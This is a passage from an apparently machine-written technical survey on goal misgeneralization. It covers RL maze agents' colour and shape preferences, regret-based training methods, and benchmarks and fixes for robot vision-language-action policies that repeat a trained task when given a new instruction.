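The same argument applies to goal-conditioned policies when a cue always agrees with the request. If the delivery robot's lamp is always on in the requested room, "go where the operator asks" and "go to the light" earn the same reward on every training trip. Unlike the CoinRun agent, the robot receives the request and could learn to use it, but doing so earns no extra reward unless some training trips pair the same cue with different requests.

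*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) extends the definition of goal misgeneralization beyond training with rewards to any learning method, and doesn't require the model to represent a goal internally. A robot that copies demonstrations can therefore meet the definition if it has learned to choose its task based on the scene.

The numbers transfer less well. A 2% share of exceptions was enough to improve one kind of agent in one game, but that is little evidence of how many conflicting requests a robot would need.

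### Is colour stronger than shape?

The Maze II agent chose the yellow gem over the red line, which suggests that such agents rely more on colour than on shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained more than 1,000 agents to investigate this behaviour and proposed a different explanation in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*.

Researchers noticed that the original test wasn't a fair comparison. The game shrinks each image from 512 × 512 to 64 × 64 pixels before the agent receives it, which made lines invisible about half the time but gems only about a fifth of the time. The researchers built a simpler maze in which both objects were always visible, then trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the random seed. Most agents still strongly preferred a yellow gem to a red line, though several had no preference. When the choice was between a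 yellow gem and a green line, many chose the line and others chose the gem. Nearly all the agents remained competent in this test.

The explanation is that a computer stores each pixel's colour as red, green and blue values, and yellow is a mixture of red and green. An agent can therefore find a yellow line by its red values or its green values, and both methods work perfectly in training. An agent that relies on red can't easily detect a green line, so it goes to the yellow gem. An agent that relies on green can detect both objects and may choose the line because of its shape.

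On plain black backgrounds, the agents that preferred a green line to a red line also tended to prefer the yellow gem to the red line. This relationship accounted for 56% of the variation between agents. The apparent preference for yellow was largely an arbitrary choice of colour channel, which could change if the agent were retrained.

Some behaviours were very rare. Among 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. A tester who examined ten of the 512 would have about a 2% chance of finding that one.

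### Maze agents with 276 choices

Brown and Young studied such preferences more systematically in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents to reach an object in 8 × 8 mazes. The object was black, red or blue and shaped like a cross, plus, diamond or ring, and they trained one agent for each of the 12 combinations. They then trained eight copies of each agent on a second goal, one copy for each red or black object. This gave 12 agents with one goal and 96 with two successive goals. For a larger analysis, they added 190 agents that had trained with an unrewarded second object in the maze.

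The tests also included green objects and two new shapes, for a total of 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Each agent played 100 episodes with every pair, and the object it reached first counted as its preference.

Training had never required the agents to rank these objects, so their choices could have been erratic. Brown and Young checked this by giving each object a score and assuming that an agent chooses A over B with probability

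P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

This formula can't describe an agent that tends to choose A over B, B over C and C over A. The researchers fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and tested them on the rest. Excluding near-ties, the scores correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of the held-out pairs. Even in unfamiliar situations, each agent's choices mostly followed a consistent ranking.

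The rankings had three main patterns:

- *Shape usually mattered more than colour.* An agent trained to reach a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects. Crosses had the strongest pull and black the weakest, perhaps because the walls were black too. There were exceptions: an agent trained on a red diamond preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds.
- *Earlier goals persisted.* An agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross still had strong preferences for blue objects and diamonds, although the second stage had never rewarded them.
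- *Old preferences could block new ones.* An agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross came to prefer red even more strongly, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross.

These agents favoured shape while the Maze II agent favoured colour, but the two results are compatible. In Maze II the line was often invisible, and the agent could detect the yellow through either of two colour channels. Brown and Young used red and blue objects, which each occupy a single channel. Their agents also process images with a *convolutional network*, which earlier research had found to favour shape. There is probably no general rule about which feature an agent favours, because this depends on the network and on how the images present each feature.

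### Predicting preferences from training history

Brown and Young also built a model that predicts an agent's preferences from the list of goals it trained on. It describes each object by a vector φ with ten entries, one for each of the four colours and six shapes. The object's value to the agent is

v(φ) = φ · S w.

Here w is a list of ten hidden variables that change during training, and S is a fixed matrix that determines how strongly each feature affects learning and how much the agent confuses one feature with another. If an agent faces objects a and b, the model's probability that it reaches a is

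e^v(a) / (e^v(a) + e^v(b) + 1),

where the 1 stands for reaching neither.

To simulate a stage of training without a second object, the model repeatedly adjusts w to make the agent more likely to reach its goal g. Learning stops when the goal's value reaches a fixed target, 1/τ. If all values start at zero, training on g gives any other object φ′ the value

v(φ′) = (1/τ) · (φ′ · SSᵀ g) / (g · SSᵀ g).

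The fraction measures how similar the two objects are for the agent. With the published values of S and τ, the target is about 1.43. Training on a red cross gives a blue cross a value of 0.90 and a red ring a value of 0.35. In a maze with both, the model predicts that the agent will go to the blue cross 50% of the time, to the red ring 29%, and to neither 21%.

The model also explains why old preferences block new ones. Training on a red diamond gives the red cross 42% of its target value, mainly because both are red. The second stage only adds the remaining 58%, so the cross shape gains less than it would have without the first stage.

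With one set of 57 fitted numbers for all 298 agents, the model correctly predicted the preferred object 87.71% of the time, or 79.03% after leaving out episodes where the agent reached neither object. On the first measure, accuracy fell to 77.28% for a version that used only the most recent goal, so earlier goals matter. It was 87.10% for a version that used all the goals but ignored their order, so order has little effect on average. When Brown and Young fitted the model only to agents with one goal, it also made useful predictions about agents with two successive goals.

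Each agent was trained only once, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that retraining with a different random seed can reverse an agent's preference. The average patterns across many agents are therefore more trustworthy than any one agent's ranking. All the agents used the same learning algorithm and the same type of maze. The model assumes that an object's value is the sum of the values of its features, so it may not work for goals such as "the cup on the shelf", where the relation between the objects matters.

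### Why rare exceptions barely affect the average

Training may need more than a few exceptions to the cue. In the lamp example, if the lamp is wrong on only 1% of training trips, following it barely lowers the robot's average return. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use the term *proxy-distinguishing shift* for a change in which the levels that distinguish the proxy from the true goal rise from a share α of training to a larger share β of later use. They prove that a training run that stops within ε of the best average return can settle on the proxy whenever α ≤ ε.

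Three grid worlds based on the earlier games test whether this happens in practice. In the standard training method, *domain randomisation*, the agent practises on levels drawn at random from a fixed distribution.

| Task | Proxy | Share of distinguishing levels needed with domain randomisation |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Go to the top left corner | about 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Go to the dish, which usually holds the cheese | about 1% |
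| Keys and Chests | Collect keys beyond those needed | about 10% |

Below these shares, agents still did well on ordinary levels. On distinguishing levels, they earned little true reward but scored highly on the proxy, so they had kept their skills and were pursuing the wrong goal.

The threshold also depends on how prominent the cue is. In Cheese on a Dish, the agent's input normally contained six copies of the dish's position and one of the cheese's. When it contained only one copy of the dish's position, even domain randomisation was fairly robust at small shares.

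Longer training helped a little. When 0.1% of levels were distinguishing, the agents in Cheese on a Dish gradually stopped going for the dish as training continued past the usual 200 million steps. When the share was lower, even 1.5 billion steps didn't match most of the methods designed to find such levels.

### Training on the levels with the most regret

Those methods use *regret*, the difference between the best possible return in a level and the return the agent gets:

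G(π; θ) = max over π′ of V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ),

where V(π; θ) is the expected return of policy π in level θ. *Minimax regret* training looks for the policy whose regret is smallest when an adversary chooses the levels:

min over π of max over Λ of G(π; Λ),

where Λ is any distribution over the available levels. If the robot follows the lamp, the adversary can choose only trips on which the lamp is in the wrong room. The mistake that cost the robot at most one percentage point on average now affects every trip, so training strongly discourages it.

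Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this works in the ideal case. A policy that can observe the whole level could in principle act optimally in every level, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε on every distribution the adversary could choose. If later use involves only levels from the available set, its distribution is one of these, so the policy's regret in use is also at most ε, whatever the value of β.

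The adversary needs to maximise regret instead of just minimising the agent's return, because an adversary that only minimises return can choose impossible levels, such as mazes where walls completely surround the cheese. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried a return-minimising adversary in Cheese in the Corner, about 80% of its levels were impossible in most training set-ups, and the agents failed to learn even the ordinary task. An impossible level has zero regret because no policy could do better.

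Practical methods approximate the adversary with a stored collection of levels. One method, PLR⊥, draws levels from the training distribution, estimates the agent's regret in each, and keeps those with the highest estimates for further training. Another, ACCEL, also makes slightly altered copies of the stored levels. In Cheese in the Corner, all the regret-based methods produced agents that went for the cheese when 1% of levels were distinguishing, while domain randomisation needed 10%. ACCEL with exact regret values was robust in all three tasks at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels tested, down to 0.001%.

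### Where regret-based training still fails

Exact regret requires knowing the best possible return, which the experimenters could calculate only because their mazes were simple. The practical alternative is to use the highest return the agent has achieved in that level. This worked badly in Keys and Chests. When chests are scarce, an agent rarely gets a high return by chance, so the estimated maximum is too low. The estimated regret is then small in the levels where the agent wastes time on unnecessary keys, and the adversary selects those levels too rarely. With this estimate, ACCEL did worse than domain randomisation.

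The methods also have trouble finding levels that almost never occur. PLR⊥ can only replay a level after drawing it at least once. ACCEL could teach the right goal even when the original distribution had no distinguishing levels, but only if its edits could create them, for example by moving the cheese out of the corner. Even some of the better agents failed to get the cheese at particular positions.

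Both the theory and the experiments assume that the reward is correct in the rare levels. This is easy to ensure for cheese in a maze, but a designer who never imagined that the cue and the goal could separate may also have written a reward that is incorrect when they do.

In principle, the same approach could train agents that take requests. The adversary would choose both the request and the scene, looking for combinations in which the two call for different actions. This requires a simulator that can generate those combinations and score the results. A fixed set of robot demonstrations that always pairs each scene with the same instruction can do neither, so however long a robot trains on it, the robot will never encounter a case where following the scene is a mistake.

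## Why do robots repeat the trained task when a familiar scene comes with a new instruction?

Robots repeat the trained task because, in most robot training data, the scene alone was enough to predict the task. A policy could copy the demonstrations well while barely using the instruction. When someone later requests a different task in the same scene, the robot often does the task it learned there instead.

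### When the image predicts the task

Suppose a robot learns from 22 demonstrations at one table. The instruction is to pick up the Coke in 20 of them, the Sprite in one, and the Fanta in one. The *conditional entropy* H(l | o) measures how uncertain the instruction l remains once the camera image o is known. Here it is 0.53 bits. It would be 1.58 bits if the three instructions were equally common, and 0 if the instruction were always the same.

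This number limits how much the instruction can contribute. As *LangForce* points out, the information that the instruction and the action share, given the image, satisfies

I(l; a | o) = H(l | o) − H(l | a, o) ≤ H(l | o).

*APT* (2026) shows that if H(l | o), the entropy of the instruction given the image, is at most ε, the best policy that uses only the image has a training loss at most ε above that of the best policy that uses both inputs. When ε is small, a policy therefore gains very little in training by learning to use language. *APT* adds that training tends to find the image-only policy because it is simpler, but the bound doesn't prove this.

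*LangForce* tests how well policies can perform using only images by training them without instructions. Such a policy nearly matched an ordinary one on 24 household tasks (44.6% against 47.8%) and did well on three of the four LIBERO groups.

| LIBERO group | Trained with instructions | Trained without instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% |
| Object | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| Long | 92.0% | 86.0% |
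| Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% |

The exception is LIBERO-Goal, where ten tasks share a scene and a policy that isn't given the instruction should average no more than about 10% success. On two large real-robot datasets, the image-only policy's training loss was 0.13, compared with 0.08 with instructions. The first loss is about 60% larger, though *LangForce* treats the two as comparable, so training on varied data does reward using the instruction to some extent.

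The Bayes' rule formula for a cloned policy also applies when the goal is an instruction. It separates the influence of the scene from that of the request:

P(a | o, l) ∝ P(a | o) · P(l | a, o).

P(a | o) is how common the action is in this scene, whatever the request. P(l | a, o) is how well the action fits the instruction. At the drinks table, P(a | o) is 0.91 for reaching towards the Coke and 0.045 for each of the other cans. If someone requests the Sprite, a policy that had learned P(l | a, o) perfectly would give the other two cans a value of 0 and always choose the Sprite. But training has hardly required the policy to learn this factor. If it estimates 0.8 for the Sprite and 0.1 for each of the other two cans, it will reach for the Coke 69% of the time and the Sprite 28% of the time.

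In this example, the instruction raises the chance that the robot takes the Sprite from about 5% to 28%, but the robot still usually takes the Coke. A policy can therefore respond to language and still fail most requests that conflict with the task it learned in that scene.

### New requests in LIBERO's scenes

Fang and colleagues built a benchmark called LIBERO-CF, short for "counterfactual", to measure how often this happens. It keeps LIBERO's scenes but gives the robot other instructions that are feasible in them. It has 50 tasks in four suites, and each model attempts each task 50 times:

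- *CF-Spatial* (15 tasks) requests objects that were only part of the background in the scene's training task.
- *CF-Object* (10 tasks) requests a different object from the trained one.
- *CF-Long* (10 tasks) requests longer tasks with new targets.
- *CF-OOD* (15 tasks) requests objects that never appeared in fine-tuning.

The *grounding rate* is the share of trials in which the gripper touches the requested object, even if the robot then drops it. The success rate is the share in which the robot completes the task. The table gives both rates for the requested task and for the trained one. The gripper can touch both objects in one trial, so the two grounding rates can add up to more than 100%.

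| Model | Touches requested object | Touches trained object | Completes requested task | Completes trained task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 83.6% | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 28.8% | 63.0% | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 30.8% | 65.6% | 13.2% | 60.9% |
| X-VLA | 37.3% | 56.1% | 13.8% | 39.3% |

π0.5 succeeds 96.9% of the time on LIBERO's own instructions. With new ones, about four out of five of its completed tasks were the trained task. Most of its failures are thus cases of goal misgeneralization. It did best on CF-Spatial, where it completed 24.4% of requests, and worst on CF-Object, with 5.8%.

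π0's no-goal baseline of 18.5%, against 51.7% for π0.5, had suggested that it depended more on language. But when the instruction requested something new, π0 carried out the trained task in 45.0% of trials. The baseline therefore greatly understated the pull of the scene, probably in part because a blank instruction is unfamiliar input.

The same habit explains why success fell almost to zero when Fei and colleagues asked for different objects. They changed the target in both the instruction and the success condition, so "pick up the alphabet soup" became "pick up the tomato sauce". In the trials they reviewed, the robots still tended to go for the soup. Picking out keywords is also unlikely to explain why rewording has little effect on OpenVLA-OFT, since its performance barely dropped when descriptions replaced the keywords.

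### What happens when the trained object is gone?

A robot might fail a new request because the trained object attracts it or because it can't do the new task. To distinguish these causes, Fang and colleagues repeated CF-Spatial with the same instructions but without the trained objects.

| Model | Touches requested object | Completes requested task |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 6.8% → 31.9% | 1.1% → 14.4% |
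| π0 | 70.9% → 92.7% | 34.4% → 51.1% |
| π0.5 | 39.3% → 68.5% | 24.4% → 54.4% |

Removing the trained object doubled average success, from 20% to 40%. For π0.5, the gain was 30 percentage points, so the robot often had the skill to follow the new instruction but didn't use it while the trained object was there. Some of the gain may have come from the table being less crowded.

Distraction by trained objects doesn't explain every failure, because π0.5 still failed 46% of the time when none were present. These tasks required it to grasp objects it had never handled in that scene, so new goals remain a problem even without the strongest visual cue.

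The places where π0.5 closed its gripper fit this account. With the trained instruction, the grasps clustered tightly around the trained object. With a new instruction, they spread over both that object and the requested one. With no instruction, they were mainly around the trained object.

### How datasets tie scenes to tasks

Large robot datasets combine recordings from many laboratories, each with its own rooms, cameras and tasks. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) examined 27 parts of Open X-Embodiment, the largest open collection. Most parts contained fewer than ten tasks, and only 165 of the roughly 182,000 tasks occurred in more than one part. The images also formed clusters with little overlap, whereas ordinary image datasets mix together.

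Xing and colleagues explain with a small model why this matters. Let u stand for what determines the right action, such as the instruction, and v for something irrelevant, such as the camera position. Two equally large datasets share no values of u or v, and within each dataset u and v are independent. The strength of the link between u and v in the combined data, on a scale from 0 to 1, is then

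4 / (C + 4),

where C is the sum of the entropies of u and v within the two datasets, in bits. If each laboratory has one task and one camera position, C is 0 and the link is perfect. If each has four equally common tasks and four equally common camera positions, C is 8 and the link falls to 1/3. Variety within each dataset weakens the cue, and so does overlap between datasets.

Even policies trained on more than a million recordings can repeat a familiar task instead of following the instruction. In one simulated scene, three such policies were told to put a spoon on a towel, a task from one part of the training data. All three consistently picked up a Coke can, a task that occurs only in another part. Both tasks occurred in training, so a new goal can't explain the failure.

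The kind of variety matters as well. In simulated tests, policies relied less on camera position as a cue when each task came with a wider range of positions, or when the ranges for different tasks lay closer together. But when Xing and colleagues raised the number of positions from two to ten and shared none of them between tasks, a small VLA called MiniVLA failed every test with unfamiliar pairings of task and camera position, because the extra positions only gave it more cues.

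The researchers then tested a real robot arm with two cameras. They fine-tuned π0 on 20 demonstrations of putting a tissue bag on a plate, filmed by the left camera, and 20 of putting a snack bag on the plate, filmed by the right camera. Both bags were on the table each time. In the test, they swapped the cameras, so each instruction came with the camera view used to train the other task. Human raters scored each trial from 0 (the robot tried to follow the instruction) to 1 (it clearly performed the other trained task).

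| Training data | Success with swapped cameras | Average shortcut score |
|---|---|---|
| The two original sets | 20% | 0.6 |
| Plus generated images from the other camera's position | 55% | 0.15 |
| Plus demonstrations of a third object from both cameras | 75% | 0 |

The third object is the most informative case because none of the added demonstrations showed the tissue bag from the right or the snack bag from the left. They only meant that each camera position no longer came with a single task, and that was enough for the robot to follow requests in pairings of task and camera position it had never practised.

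In a second experiment, the training demonstrations paired a banana with the left camera and a yellow tablecloth, and a watermelon with the right camera and a bare table. Each demonstration included only one fruit, but the test included both. π0's shortcut score was 0.8, and it fell to 0.25 after the researchers digitally swapped the fruits between the training scenes. The same fix helped less in simulation, where the score fell from 1.0 to 0.68. Each real-robot condition had only ten trials, so the large differences are more trustworthy than the exact values.

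### Amplifying the instruction

Some repairs leave the trained policy alone and change how it computes its actions. In *counterfactual action guidance*, Fang and colleagues compute one action with the instruction, a_cond, and another from the image alone, a_uncond. The robot then carries out

a = a_uncond + ω · (a_cond − a_uncond).

The difference in brackets is the effect of the instruction, and ω controls how strongly to amplify it. With ω = 1, the policy behaves as before.

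Suppose the Coke is on the left of the drinks table and the requested Sprite is on the right. From the image alone, the model predicts a movement of 1 cm to the left. With the instruction added, it predicts 0.2 cm to the left, a difference of 0.8 cm. With ω = 1.5, the result is −1 + 1.5 × 0.8 = 0.2, so the gripper moves 0.2 cm to the right. With ω = 3, it moves 1.4 cm to the right, which may be too far for a precise grasp. If the instruction doesn't change the prediction, the difference is zero and changing ω doesn't change the movement.

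The image-only action can come from the same policy with a blank instruction, or from a second policy trained without instructions. On LIBERO-CF, using the blank instruction raised π0.5's success at the requested task from 13.2% to 16.8% and reduced completions of the trained task from 60.9% to 43.5%. Using the second policy raised success to 21.7% and reduced completions of the trained task to 36.2%.

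Guidance was therefore much better at stopping the trained task than at getting the robot to do the requested one. If no trial completed both tasks, the share that completed neither rose from about 26% to 42% with the second version. The pattern was stronger for π0, whose trained-task completions fell from 45.0% to 25.8% while its success at the requested task rose by less than one point. On CF-Spatial, guidance raised π0.5's success rate from 24.4% to 31.6%, about a quarter of the gain from removing the trained object.

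Guidance helped real robots more. Fang and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 in several scenes, usually with 20 demonstrations of one task and one of each of two others, and guidance raised average success by 17.2 points. But in some scenes the robot still often repeated the trained task. When told to go for the left or right of three identical cups, the unguided robot went for the middle cup, its trained target, in 15 of 20 trials, and the guided robot did so in 12.

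*Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* uses nearly the same guidance formula and also trains the policy on many rewordings of each instruction. In its most relevant test, the researchers removed two tasks from LIBERO-Goal's training set but kept the objects involved in other tasks. They then briefly trained π0.5 on a few demonstrations of the missing tasks. Averaged over three lengths of this extra training, guidance gave no benefit. Success was 49.7% with neither method, 48.0% with guidance alone, 55.7% with rewordings alone and 53.0% with both.

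The same paper reports that guidance raised π0's success rate with blank instructions from 25.2% to 63.4%, and counts this as greater robustness. But a robot that completes the intended task without an instruction must have inferred the task from the scene, so this gain isn't evidence that it follows instructions better.

### Making the scene a less reliable guide

Other repairs change training itself. The method in *LangForce* trains one branch of the network on images alone and another on images plus instructions. An extra training term rewards internal action signals that help to predict the instruction beyond what the image already reveals:

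log p(l | a, o) − log p(l | o).

The robot uses only the branch with instructions, so the repair doesn't slow it down. Average success rose from 47.8% to 52.6% on the household tasks. On a real robot with four vegetables in the same scene, it rose from 59% to 81%. But the policy had trained on requests for all four vegetables, so this result shows better control over familiar requests. It doesn't show whether the robot would obey a new request in a scene that had only one request in training.

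Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, target the cue more directly. During training, a small classifier learns to identify the task from the image features, while the part of the network that produces those features learns to make the classifier fail. A new classifier can still identify the task after this "scrubbing", so the cue isn't erased. But the features keep changing during training, which makes the instruction a steadier guide to the right action.

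In their main experiment, two LIBERO tasks each had their own camera position during training. The test swapped the positions, so both instructions and both views were familiar. The table gives averages over three training runs, before and after scrubbing.

| Model | Success with swapped views | Attempts the task the view suggests | Success with trained views |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 10% → 73% | 0% → 0% | 62% → 74% |
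| MiniVLA | 0% → 26% | 100% → 0% | 50% → 44% |
| π0 | 0% → 48% | 99% → 0% | 70% → 69% |
| π0.5 | 0% → 28% | 100% → 28% | 66% → 45% |

For π0.5, scrubbing worked in only two of the three runs and reduced performance with the trained views. Scrubbing also needs a setting that balances it against ordinary training. Gerigk and colleagues chose that setting partly by its success in swapped tests, so the gains may be smaller for a developer who can't run such tests in advance. All the experiments used just two tasks.

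The first row shows that the data aren't the whole cause. SmolVLA is much smaller than π0 and was trained on the same demonstrations, but it never pursued the task the camera position suggested. When Gerigk and colleagues replaced its pretrained vision-language model with the one inside π0, it became much more prone to follow the view. Substituting one with better general benchmark scores also made the problem worse. In the shortcut-prone models, the image pushed the early layers towards the task suggested by the view, and the later layers made little use of the instruction to correct this.

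Making a policy attend more to words is less effective. A training penalty on attention to the image raised the relative influence of language above 90% on one internal measure, but π0 still followed the wrong view in 68% of trials.

Scrubbing works for cues the robot can safely ignore, such as camera position. But in LIBERO-CF, the cue is often the set of objects on the table, which the robot needs to locate. In *Same Scene, Different Task*, Yang, Na and colleagues (2026) instead train the policy on conflicts between scene and instruction. For example, if the demonstrations show a yellow cube going onto a yellow plate and a green cube onto a green plate, their method, CRAFT, pairs an image from the yellow demonstration with the new instruction "put the yellow cube on the green plate".

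Nobody recorded the right movement for this pair, and copying the movement from the green demonstration would fail because the objects are in different positions. CRAFT gets around this in three steps:

1. The network produces one signal for the skill it needs now, such as "place on the green plate", and a separate signal for the visual situation.
2. CRAFT takes the skill signal from the image with the changed instruction, and the visual signal from a real demonstration of that skill.
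3. It trains the skill signal so that the two together reproduce the movement in the real demonstration.

The policy thus learns that the changed instruction requires a different skill, even though the image suggests the old one. CRAFT improved success on new combinations for three VLAs in two simulated benchmarks and on a real robot. It needs demonstrations of every skill, so it can't help when an instruction requires an entirely new one.

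### A few conflicting demonstrations

The most direct fix is to record demonstrations of the other tasks in the same scene. Fang and colleagues tested this on four real-robot tasks, each in a scene that already had 20 demonstrations of a different, dominant task. The table combines the results of ten trials per task.

| Demonstrations of each requested task | π0.5 alone | π0.5 with guidance |
|---|---|---|
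| 0 | 3 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| 1 | 8 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| 2 | 22 of 40 | 30 of 40 |

Two demonstrations raised success from 8% to 55%, a much larger gain than guidance produced without demonstrations. The demonstrations both provide evidence that the scene doesn't determine the task and show the required movement, so the experiment can't separate these two benefits. Guidance added to the gain at each step, which suggests that even a little conflicting data gives it a useful signal to amplify.

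None of these repairs makes robots reliably follow arbitrary requests. With the better form of guidance, π0.5 completed only 21.7% of LIBERO-CF's new requests and carried out the trained task more often than the requested one. The larger recoveries, such as 75% with Xing and colleagues' third object, came from tests in which both instructions were familiar and only their pairing with the view was new.

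### Do newer models still do it?

*π0.7* (2026) describes a successor to π0.5 that handled two such conflicts much better than π0.5 and π0.6 did. One task in its training data was to clear a table by putting rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub, and the first test asked the robot to put dishes in the bin and rubbish in the tub. The second test asked it to move food from a microwave to a fridge, although the developers had recorded this task only from fridge to microwave.

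The model's training differed in many ways, so its developers' comparison doesn't isolate the cause. The data covered more tasks and settings, and the input could include the current subtask, a description of how well the demonstrator performed, and pictures of the next subgoal. With these additions, the same scene comes with more varied requests, which should make the request more informative. The results show that learning from demonstrations doesn't always make a robot repeat the usual task in a scene.

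However, a model that follows the words more closely can still fail to carry out the instruction. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that in rearranged scenes, the model GR00T-N1.6 followed every spatial instruction but only 5% of those that identified the target by colour, because the word "red" triggered a downward movement wherever the red object was.

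## Why does a familiar instruction fail when the objects change places?

A familiar instruction fails because it nearly always came with the same movement in training. LIBERO has 50 demonstrations of putting the alphabet soup in the basket, and the soup stands in almost the same place in all of them. A policy can learn which way to reach from the words alone, and never learn to look for the soup. If someone then switches the positions of the soup and a carton of milk, the robot may pick up the milk when told to pick up the soup.

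Here the robot uses the instruction to recall a memorized movement. The delivery robot would make the same mistake if it had learned "lounge" as "second door on the left" and the lounge and the bedroom then traded places. A swap creates a new layout and also breaks a correlation between a word and a place. This failure is the reverse of the one in which the scene predicts the task and the robot ignores the instruction.

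### Two rules that fit the same demonstrations

Chen, Hou and colleagues describe two idealised policies. For a camera image o and an instruction l, the *grounded policy* is

π_ground(a | o, l) = π(a | loc(o, r(l))).

Here r(l) is the object the instruction refers to, and loc(o, r(l)) is where that object is in the current scene. The *lookup policy* is

π_lookup(a | o, l) = π(a | k(l)), with k(l) = argmin over j of d(f(l), f(l_j)).

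The function f turns an instruction into a vector, d measures the distance between two vectors, and l_j is the j-th instruction from training. The lookup policy finds the training instruction most similar to the new one and repeats the movement paired with it.

Suppose the soup was on the left and the milk on the right in every demonstration.

| Test | Grounded policy | Lookup policy |
|---|---|---|
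| Training scene, "put the soup in the basket" | reaches left | reaches left |
| Same scene, reworded request | reaches left | reaches left |
| Soup and milk swapped, original request | reaches right | reaches left |
| Training scene, "put the soup on the plate" | puts it on the plate | puts it in the basket |

The two policies behave identically on the training data, so no training loss computed from those data can favour one over the other. Chen, Hou and colleagues show this for *flow matching*, the method by which π0.5 and many other VLAs generate movements. The network starts with random noise a₀ and learns how to turn it into the demonstrated movement a. At an intermediate point a_t = (1 − t)·a₀ + t·a, with t between 0 and 1, the network has to predict the remaining direction, a − a₀. The prediction with the lowest average error is

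v*(a_t, t | o, l) = E[ a − a₀ | a_t, t, o, l ].

If the instruction almost determines the movement, this nearly equals E[ a − a₀ | a_t, t, k(l) ], which doesn't depend on the image. A network can then reach a low loss without inferring the required movement from the image. The derivation shows that the objective permits the lookup rule, but it doesn't prove that networks learn it.

More demonstrations of the same kind don't help. Chen, Hou and colleagues trained π0.5 on 25%, 50% and 100% of the LIBERO demonstrations for the same number of steps. Even with all the data, success with swapped objects was at least 34 percentage points below success on the unchanged tasks. In LIBERO-Object, success with swapped objects fell from 39.6% to 23.8% as the data quadrupled, though each figure comes from a single training run.

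### How far success falls

*LIBERO-PRO* changes one feature of the LIBERO tasks at a time. The swap test switches the objects' starting places but keeps the instruction, while the changed-task test uses an instruction that specifies a different object or outcome. Chen, Hou and colleagues tested the released versions of π0.5 and GR00T-N1.7, a VLA whose architecture differs from that of π0.5. The table gives success rates in per cent, each based on 500 trials.

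| Model and test | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, unchanged | 98.4 | 98.6 | 96.4 | 91.8 |
| π0.5, reworded | 98.0 | 99.0 | 94.6 | 90.8 |
| π0.5, new appearance | 98.0 | 94.4 | 88.8 | 66.8 |
| π0.5, swapped | 46.6 | 18.2 | 34.2 | 9.4 |
| π0.5, changed task | 53.0 | 11.0 | 21.2 | 17.0 |
| GR00T, unchanged | 93.6 | 95.6 | 94.2 | 89.0 |
| GR00T, swapped | 1.2 | 0.0 | 2.2 | 0.2 |
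| GR00T, changed task | 51.4 | 9.0 | 10.0 | 10.2 |

Swapping positions or changing the task lowered both models' scores by at least 42 points in every group. Rewording the instruction, which leaves the old movement correct, lowered them by at most 5.

Published scores for changed tasks may be unreliable because the benchmark's released code could give the policy the old instruction. The public leaderboard lists π0.5 at 1% on these tasks, but *RageVLA* (Singh and Kanjilal, 2026) cites a re-evaluation in which it scored 26% when given the new instruction. The swap scores aren't affected because the instruction stays the same.

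Small displacements lower success much less than swaps do. Singh and Kanjilal moved the target object in LIBERO-Object along one axis of the table, and π0.5 succeeded 91% of the time at 7 cm, 60% at 14 cm, 11% at 28 cm and never at 35 cm. A policy that replayed a fixed path would probably have failed at much smaller displacements, so π0.5 must make some use of its camera input.

### The right movement towards the wrong object

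Of 381 hand-labelled trials of π0.5, 69% showed familiar behaviour, 27% followed or nearly followed the changed requirement, and 4% collapsed. The table breaks down some of the changes. In the tests with moved objects, "original behaviour" means going for whatever is in the target's old place.

| LIBERO group and change | Trials | Original behaviour | Another trained task | Followed the change | Collapsed |
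|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal: new verb | 33 | 27 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Goal: new object | 33 | 12 | 12 | 9 | 0 |
| Goal: several changes to the instruction | 30 | 7 | 21 | 0 | 2 |
| Spatial: new destination | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Object: target swapped with another object | 30 | 25 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Object: target moved by 10 cm | 30 | 0 | 4 | 25 | 1 |
| Object: swapped, then moved by 10 cm | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

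The third row is hard to explain if the policy ignores language, because changing several words of the instruction in LIBERO-Goal's shared scene made the robot switch to a different trained task in 21 of 30 trials. The words influenced the robot but led it to the wrong remembered task, a failure Chen, Hou and colleagues call *instruction-action binding*.

In the last three rows, the policy used live vision to guide its grasp but not to check which object it was grasping. When the target moved by 10 cm, the arm usually followed it. When another object took the target's place, the arm usually picked up that object. In the final test, the wrong object was put in the target's old place and then moved by 10 cm, and the arm followed it in all nine trials.

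The earlier model π0 had a similar fault. *VLAs are Confined yet Capable of Generalizing to Novel Instructions* (2025) describes a test in which π0 received internal text signals for picking up the wine bottle. The bottle stood within reach in a new place, but the arm went to where it had stood in the demonstrations. π0 responded to "cream cheese" roughly as if it meant whatever was in the cream cheese's place. The researchers used this behavior to make π0 pick up objects that had never appeared in those scenes, by placing each one where a familiar object used to be. The average success rate was 85% on four tasks.

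GR00T-N1.7 also fell back on familiar behaviour in 73% of the 381 tests and followed the change in 14%. It collapsed in 13%, more often than π0.5 did.

The scene alone can act as a cue. *LIBERO-PRO* describes robots that carried out the usual task when the instruction was a meaningless string such as "xxx". Outside LIBERO-Goal, the layout and the instruction each identify the trained task, so a policy can use either one to retrieve it. Breaking the link between one of these cues and the task may leave the other link intact.

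### Replacing the policy's internal state

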